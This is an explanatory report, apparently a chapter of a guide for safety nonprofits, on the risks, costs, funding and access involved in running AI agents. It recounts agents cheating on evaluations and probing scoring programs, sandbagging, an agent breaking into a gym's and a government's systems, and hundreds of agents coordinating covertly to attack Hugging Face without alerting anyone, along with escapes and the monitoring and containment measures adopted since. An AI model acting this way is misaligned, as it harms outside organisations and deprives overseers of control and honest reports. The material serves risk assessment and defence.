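*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules. Every model AISI checked in its cybersecurity tests tried this some of the time, and more capable models were not consistently better or worse. The US standards agency NIST describes one form of cheating, in which an agent solves a test with information it wasn't meant to have. The policy institute that has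 two agents research each country's laws could run into this. If the second agent can open the first one's folder, it may copy the answers, and their agreement would then be no evidence that the answers are right. Asking the agents afterwards whether they cheated wouldn't help much, because models in AISI's tests did not reliably admit to cheating and called their own behaviour wrong less than half the time.

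An agent's unauthorised actions can harm people outside the organisation using it. According to the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, a man asked an agent to book him into a gym class, and it broke into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list. An experimental OpenAI model was asked to find out how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figure, it got into a government statistics service without permission and copied internal files and login details, according to SmartMania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records, and has apologised. A policy analyst might easily give an agent a similar question, and a nonprofit whose agent broke into a ministry would have trouble getting further meetings there.

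Sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work, is hard to tell from an honest failure. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI found examples of sandbagging in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, though the company said this doesn't mean the model routinely deceives users. An agent has no obvious reason to sandbag in an ordinary literature review. The danger is greater for groups that use agents to test other models or do safety research, where a misaligned agent could benefit from failing.

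An agent can leak information without intending harm. Through prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page can get it to send out whatever else it has open.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents exceeding their instructions began in May 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training couldn't get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in a shared internal service in case another agent had the file. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate this way.

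OpenAI had several chances to notice. One of its teams saw some of the messages in late May. In late June, an alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the service in this way, and they decided the test didn't have to stop. In early July, the agents' activity took the service down. The company repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that agents were cooperating.

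By the next day, agents had set up a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it to help one another cheat on a test of hacking skills, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The attackers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

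Some agents recognised that people had not approved the attack. A few of them stayed out, while others joined after fellow agents encouraged them, according to the Center for AI Safety. None of the 1,200 agents alerted a human, and NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that at most six considered it. An organisation therefore shouldn't count on agents in the same fleet to report one another.

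Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and made its own announcement on 21 July. It investigated with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the separate outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company.

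Their account is good evidence of what the agents did, but they relied so heavily on AI to analyse their roughly 1,300 transcripts that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's safeguards. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's statements about those questions and about the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

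The agents had found a general way to cheat within hours, so they did not need Hugging Face for that. Greenblatt says their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked, so that it would accept their cheating. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Hard tasks made the trouble much more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that could reason for longer also joined in more often. Hard tasks also preceded the incidents with the missing file in May and the Australian spending figure. In a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's own systems. Accepting "none found" as an answer, as the policy institute does, removes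 some of the pressure that preceded all of these incidents and has almost no downside.

OpenAI has since tightened its controls. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now trains models without live internet access, monitors all activity by its most capable research models, and can stop their output within 35 seconds. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitors, they raised an alarm more than 30 hours before agents breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easy test, because the engineers knew what they were looking for. But in September the monitors flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training and testing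 of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, after Claude attacked three organisations during Anthropic's testing.

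A nonprofit's agents usually have protections that the agents in July lacked. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. In the company's preliminary experiments, using the scaffold and instructions from its commercial coding product cut attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of their earlier level. The gym case suggests that ordinary users still can't assume that their agents will behave well.

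### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the models' cheating rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
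| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even a low rate of cheating matters in a large fleet. If each of the 80 agents that read papers on DNA screening cheated independently at the rate in the table, the chance of at least one cheating would be 47% with Astra and 96% with either Claude model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 50 of the 80 would cheat. The real numbers would probably be lower, because filling in a form about ten papers presumably offers fewer loopholes than a test designed to detect cheating. In Anthropic's August study of alignment failures, 2.4% of attempts involved suspected cheating.

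A model that rarely cheats may still overstep in other ways. In AISI's simulations, an earlier version of Astra, GPT-6, carried out a complete attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models rank differently again on resistance to hidden instructions. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives success rates for attacks that use hidden instructions of 2.3% on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, but its model's poor result here doesn't suggest favouritism. A group choosing a model should look at the test closest to its own work. For agents that read hundreds of unfamiliar web pages, that is probably the one on hidden instructions.

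AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Precautions for a group without a security team

A nonprofit of ten people can't watch its agents around the clock, so it should concentrate on limiting what they can do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that the more access an agent has, and the higher the stakes, the more harm it can do by making a mistake or exceeding its instructions.

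An agent that compares incident laws needs to read public web pages and write to one folder, but it doesn't need access to the donor database or the power to delete anything. Software settings should enforce these limits, and the instructions should repeat them. When AISI told GPT-6 Astra that anything not on its list was out of bounds, the model overstepped much less often. OpenAI now restricts its research agents to approved network destinations. Agents with such limits get stuck when they need something nobody thought of. If agents request one extra website per country and each request takes an analyst two minutes, handling the requests for 30 countries takes an hour.

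Agents should also have their own accounts, separate from those of staff and other projects. In OpenAI's case, many agents shared one login, which they used to build their first message board, and the company removed it from new research work in July. At the policy institute, the two sets of agents should have separate accounts so neither can read the other's answers. The analysts can then see which set did what, and cancel one account while the other agents keep working. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and to review recent activity. A nonprofit could do both at the end of every project. Setting up and closing the accounts might take an hour.

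A person should approve anything that reaches the outside world, such as an email, a public post or a form on a government website. OpenAI recommends a setting in its coding product that has a second model review risky steps and either block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident. Approval takes little work but can cause long delays. If requests arrive evenly around the clock and somebody answers them at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., the average wait is 6 hours and 40 minutes, so an agent that needs three approvals in a row loses about 20 hours. Agents should prepare all their emails before asking for approval. Reading a public page shouldn't need approval, because people who get hundreds of requests a day will soon approve them without looking.

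Agents should not have access to hazardous biological data or confidential files. Gray Swan found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a group can't rely on a model to refuse. Even Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%, or about one in 43, is far too high a risk for a whistleblower's name. Agents' output may also be sensitive. A table of how many dangerous sequences each screening program misses is useful to a biosecurity group, but a list of which sequences get through could help an attacker. The analyst should leave the column for those sequences out of the form and read any papers that require it herself. At 15 minutes each, 12 such papers would take her three hours.

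An agent that works with confidential text should have no internet access, and the agents that search the web should have no access to the text. Running a model on the group's own computers also keeps the files away from the AI company. Hugging Face did this while investigating the attack, after the safeguards of commercial models had blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the stolen login details in its records stayed on its own systems during the analysis. But open models were generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tests, so running one locally doesn't make it safe to connect it to the web. The group also has to maintain the computers and may have to accept a weaker model.

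For the comparison of incident laws, spending an hour each on extra websites, accounts, approvals and sorting out confidential notes would raise the human work from 43 hours to 47. The project would still be 2.9 times as fast as doing it by hand, down from 3.2. Checking for cheating can take longer. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and says the extra work delays reliable results.

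Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agents. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The policy institute could adopt the same rule, because interrupting a run loses very little of its agents' work.

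## Paying for AI labour and getting access to it

With the extra security precautions, the policy institute's comparison of incident laws takes 47 hours of human work. If an analyst's hour costs $75 in salary and overheads, that comes to about $3,500. Two agents for each of 27 countries would add about $1,400 if every run cost as much as an average task in a recent benchmark of office and technical work. People cost more than agents on a project this small, but a group that wants hundreds of agents working all year needs far more money than most nonprofits have. It also needs AI companies to keep selling it good models.

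### From tokens to finished work

Developers charge one rate for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher rate for those it writes (output). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra and a quarter as much for GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

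Agents read far more than they write, because the model has to process the whole conversation again at every step. If each of $n$ steps adds $k$ tokens, the model reads

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each, that is 10.1 million tokens, though only 200,000 of them are new. Developers therefore keep a copy of the earlier text (a cache) and charge much less for rereading it, $0.20 per million tokens in Fable's case. If the model itself writes 500 of the tokens in each step, the run costs about $5.60 with the cache and $83 without it, ignoring a small surcharge for storage. A run of 200 steps costs about $15 with the cache, so one long task is dearer than two short ones.

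Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million while doing the firm's set of tasks at its highest effort setting. The average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54, or about $36 per hour of running time. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $4 an hour in Anthropic's August experiments.

The highest effort setting is often poor value. On an earlier and cheaper set of tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at maximum effort, for $3.76 per task, and 65 at the next setting down, for $2.72. Anthropic also charges half price for batches of requests that can wait. This suits agents filling in hundreds of separate forms, but not an agent that needs one result before it can make its next request.

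Tokens are only part of the price of a usable result. If $T$ is the cost of the tokens for one attempt, $E$ the cost of any computing for experiments, $R$ the cost of a person's review and $p$ the chance that the attempt succeeds, then

$$\text{cost per usable result} = \frac{T + E + R}{p}$$

provided that somebody has to review the failures too. Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects. At that success rate, with $26.54 of tokens and half an hour of review per attempt, a usable result costs $155, of which $91 pays for review. Combining two different tests in this way gives only a rough figure, but it shows that even a free model would save less than half of the cost.

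Experiments can cost more than either. In Anthropic's August study, at the same rental price as before, GPUs cost twice as much as agents in runs on small models and eight times as much in runs on large models.

### What $1 million a year buys

The table assumes that the whole million goes on agents and experiments, and that a full-time reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year reviewing. The review times are guesses.

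| Work | Cost of one unit | Units for $1 million | Review per unit | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long research task with Fable 5.2 at full effort | $26.54 | 37,700 | 30 minutes | 13 |
| Reading one paper and filling in a form | $0.50 | 2,000,000 | 1 minute on average | 22 |
| Two-day alignment experiment on a small model | $2,880 | 350 | 40 hours | 9 |

Thirteen reviewers would cost about $1.4 million, more than the agents cost. If the $1 million has to cover both agents and reviewers, it pays for 15,600 attempts at long research tasks and about five reviewers, whose pay uses 59% of the money. This would produce roughly 6,400 usable pieces of work a year.

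Money hardly limits how much AI agents can read. Having two agents read each of the biosecurity analyst's 400 papers would cost $400. At that rate, reading every paper on DNA screening would cost less than $2 million, because there are fewer than two million of them.

A cheaper model makes the shortage of reviewers worse. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI compared Astra at its second-highest setting with Fable at its highest, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks, so buyers should repeat the comparison on their own work. But if Astra could do the long research tasks at 5% of Fable's price, a million dollars would buy about 750,000 attempts, and reviewing them would take 250 people.

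The cost of using thousands of agents also depends on how long they run. At $36 an hour per agent, $1 million keeps three agents running day and night for a year, compared with 28 at $4 an hour. Running a thousand agents continuously would cost $35 million a year at the lower rate and $316 million at the higher one.

### Grants of $100 million

Hobbhahn thinks funders should be ready to pay bills of that size. He believes AI could transform the world within a few years and wants funders to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety for the next two or three years. Higher salaries and faster hiring can't absorb that much, so he looks to automated labour. His proposed grants would grow in stages.

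| Stage | Running the pipeline | Staff and overheads | What the group has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $3 million | $2 million | More spending produces more safety, on a measure agreed with the funder |
| Expansion | $10 million | $4 million | Four more points on the same graph, with little sign of diminishing returns |
| Large scale | $100 million | $8 million | The method works well enough to publish or to bring into AI companies |

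One possible measure is the number of tendencies a pipeline finds inside a model that an expert agrees are distinct and clearly dangerous. How that number grows with spending matters a great deal. If a pipeline has found 10 after spending $100,000, 20 after $1 million and 30 after $10 million, the graph is a straight line when spending is on a logarithmic scale, but each batch of ten costs about ten times as much as the last. If the trend continued, the next ten would cost $9 million each.

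The largest grant includes too little staff time for people to check most of the work it would fund. At $75 an hour, $8 million buys about 107,000 hours of review, or 1.7 minutes for each of the 3.8 million long research tasks that $100 million would buy. The grant therefore makes sense only for pipelines in which software scores nearly everything. This fits Hobbhahn's first choice, training monitors against agents that try to evade them, and his second, automated searches for situations in which a model behaves badly. He is much less sure how to spend such sums on conceptual research and expects many early grants there to fail. His group, Apollo Research, is building a monitoring product, so he has an interest in the first choice.

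Hobbhahn concedes that pipelines may raise the score without making anything safer. He says the funder would then have learned something and should stop. He wants a public programme because applicants currently assume funders would refuse such a request, and people able to run a project of this size have other offers. Companies could apply too, if they used the money for the public benefit and published the results.

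Other people question much smaller sums. An organisation usually thinks hard before creating a job, but it may let a researcher spend a year's salary on computing in a few weeks without asking how the experiment would reduce existential risk. A common reply is that $10,000 of computing is trivial beside the salaries of the people running the experiment, which is true of a single experiment but not of a pipeline that runs every night. Hobbhahn's stages are a reasonable way to handle the difference.

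Forethought wants funders of macrostrategy to be ready to spend far more than $100 million on inference. Such spending is harder to justify at present because a macrostrategy pipeline has no score to plot against it. Cooper and colleagues' ratings of arguments could eventually provide one if models learn to predict them well enough.

### How much money there is

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, estimated in spring 2026 that about $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy, most of it in Anthropic shares. Another person whose judgement he respects put the total at about $40 billion. AI safety nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year.

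Even the lower figure would last for decades at that rate, and for longer if the money grew. Stein-Perlman calculates that $1 billion a year for eight years costs only about $2 billion today. That works if investments double every year, since

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{128} \approx 2$$

At a return of 20% a year, the same eight years would cost $4.6 billion, which is still a small part of the total.

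He thinks more grants to existing groups would not use the money well, because the best remaining opportunities are already several times worse than the average grant, and doubling the spending would roughly halve their value again. He can think of only two uses that might absorb almost unlimited sums: buying AI labour during a period of very fast AI progress, and buying control of distant galaxies afterwards. But he doubts that philanthropists could spend $10 billion on AI labour effectively, and he knows of few promising proposals.

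The time needed to review agents' work supports his doubt. Ten billion dollars would buy 377 million long research tasks at current prices. Reviewing each one for half an hour would occupy about 126,000 people, but only a few thousand work on risks from AI. Spending that much would require agents that can check most of one another's work, or problems such as software security, where a test can show whether a fix works.

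### Spend now or save for crunch time

Funders who follow Cotra's advice to spend heavily on AI labour in crunch time have to decide how much to save for it. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast episode, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should keep most of their money until AI is rapidly improving AI. They think investments in AI could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original sum. Organisations are hard to expand today because good people are hard to hire, and AI workers would remove that obstacle. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might also find extraordinary bargains for a while.

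MacAskill and Davidson also discuss how waiting to give could go wrong. New donors might fund everything worthwhile first. A donor's values might change over the years, so they consider handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. MacAskill also worries that giving money away well may require years of learning from real projects, which AI labour can't shorten. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

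A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor give away about 5% of the budget by the end of 2029. Carol N (2026) replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that the donor should give away 30% to 50% by then. Carol N's main argument is that other future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If the donor waits until that $1 billion grows to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share will be 1%.

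This comparison assumes $100 billion a year in new donations even before share prices rise. Stein-Perlman's $100 billion is the whole fund, and he expected annual giving to rise only to about $2 billion by the time Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. If $2 billion a year grew tenfold, a donor with $10 billion would still provide a third of the total. Waiting therefore does dilute a donor's share, but perhaps far less than Carol N suggests. Anthropic has since gone public, and Stein-Perlman expected staff to be able to sell about six months after that, so the new money will probably start to arrive in 2027.

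Carol N also argues that, whatever the size of the fund, grants made now create organisations that can use more money later, and donors learn from the results. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that policymakers take years to trust an institution, and that new funders may not be ready before crunch time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks saving is plainly wrong. He argues that by the time the investments pay off, people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding, and that investing in AI may hasten the danger. Carol N traces part of this disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are vastly better than others, so he sees more use for money after the most dangerous period.

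*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an older model that shows why a high return isn't enough reason for donors to invest their money instead of spending it on safety. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety and how much to invest. If they haven't paid for enough research by the time AI reaches human level, everyone dies and the savings are worth nothing.

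Falling prices are a separate reason to wait, and they affect some purchases much more than others. Let $g$ be the growth of the investment over a year, $d$ the factor by which the same labour gets cheaper, and $q$ the risk that next year is too late or that nobody will sell the labour. Waiting a year buys more if

$$g \times d \times (1 - q) > v$$

where $v$ is how many times more valuable the work is now than it would be in a year. With a return of 30%, labour at a third of the price and a 30% risk, the left side is 2.7. A donor should then buy inference today only for work that is at least 2.7 times as valuable now. Human salaries won't fall to a third, so $d$ is about 1 for them and the left side is 0.91. That favours paying people now, even if their work would be just as valuable next year.

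Assuming that prices fall to a third may be cautious for ordinary tasks. In November, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. But the best models have not become cheap. Anthropic lowered Fable's token prices by only a fifth between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Newer models may also use more tokens. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as much, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading text by 75%.

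So a funder could sensibly save most of its inference budget while spending now on reviewers, benchmarks, small pilots and anything slow to build. One reader of Carol N's reply gave the example of growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions. MacAskill's position is closer to this than you might guess from the 5%, because he thinks the best grants today often let a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time.

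### Models that outsiders can't buy

Money saved to pay for AI labour is of no use if no company will sell that labour. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. Staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

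These anonymous accounts describe a debate, not a decision, but there are precedents. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI was planning to give a similar model only to a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using another model for coding, agent work and producing data, and that the company had no plan to sell it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions, and its advantage over the released models was smaller than Mythos Preview's had been.

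At the recent pace, a delay of a few months would matter a great deal. The longest time horizon roughly quadrupled between August 2025 and February 2026, so an outside group six months behind would have had agents with about a quarter of the horizon. The gap could be even larger in crunch time.

AI companies already restrict what outsiders can do with the models they sell. Fable 5.2 passes many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker Claude models. Security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic for fewer restrictions, and a biosecurity nonprofit should apply long before it needs this access. These programmes don't help groups working on treaties or macrostrategy, whose subjects aren't restricted and who need the most capable model. Access can also fail without warning. In 2026, Anthropic's customers temporarily lost all access to Fable 5.

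Mills mentions a possible compromise, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders use them through products for science, mathematics and business. A safety group could then submit a problem and receive an answer. But if the group couldn't see the agent's steps or choose its scaffold, it would be much less able to check how the agent reached the answer.

### Agreements and fallbacks

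Forethought wants groups to get computing providers to promise in advance to rent them capacity, and AI companies to promise them priority access to new models. These agreements should guarantee an amount of work or a share of capacity rather than a price per token, because a fixed price will soon look expensive. An agreement with an AI company should also specify how many days after the company's own staff the group gets a new model, and what happens if the company decides never to release it.

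A reservation is a kind of insurance. If a funder pays $5 million for the right to buy $50 million of inference at the market price, and there is a 20% chance that it couldn't otherwise buy any, the fee is worth paying if the labour would be worth at least $25 million more than its price. In crunch time it might be worth far more. But a company under commercial pressure or government orders may break its promise, and a court case would take longer than crunch time. Promises from computing providers are probably easier to enforce, but they only help a group that has a model to run.

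An open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, is the obvious fallback because no company can take back a copy. Open models are also cheap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported in mid-2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.2, cost between $0.26 and $0.58 per task. On strategy and operations tasks, Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 each and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03, and their scores differed by 12 points.

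A group that runs an open model itself will pay more than those prices. If the model needs eight GPUs at $4 an hour each, keeping it available all year costs $280,000, which would buy between half a million and a million GLM-5.2 tasks from a hosting company. A small group should probably pay a host for everyday work, keep a copy of the weights, and rent its own GPUs only for confidential files or in an emergency. It can test the fallback by giving the open model an old project and comparing the results with the ones it has already checked.

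Future open models may be harder to get. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The warning may be justified, since anyone can use such a model to help with an attack, but both companies would gain from restrictions on competitors that give their models away. A safety group has to judge such restrictions on their merits, even though they could remove its own fallback.

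### Depending on the companies

A nonprofit that works on risks from AI may get its money from Anthropic's shareholders and its labour from Anthropic's models. This can affect its judgement even if everyone involved is honest. If the $100 billion in Stein-Perlman's estimate were all in Anthropic shares, a law that cut their value by 20% would cost the field $20 billion, or twenty years of its spending at the 2026 rate. A treaty to slow AI down could easily have that effect, so analysts who favour one would be supporting a policy that could shrink their own future budget.

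Donated AI labour raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it donated $100 million in access credits so that organisations could audit their own systems for security holes. But credits buy only the donor's models, and a group that builds its scaffold and habits around those models will find it hard to switch when the credits run out.

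An AI company may also see what its critics are doing with its models. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some customers can arrange for it to keep none. A policy group drafting a law that an AI company opposes would be unwise to use that company's model on default settings. It could use a competitor's model or an open one instead.

Most groups would lose too much by refusing all contact with the companies, because only the companies can give them unreleased models to test. Even the unpaid outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to accept OpenAI's limits. A group can at least pay for its own tokens, publish what it receives from each company, and limit the share of its budget that depends on any one of them. It can also ask for a written promise that published criticism won't affect its access, and keep its specifications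 and tests in a form that works with any model. The policy institute's agents cost about $1,400, so it could do all of its research on incident laws without a company's help.
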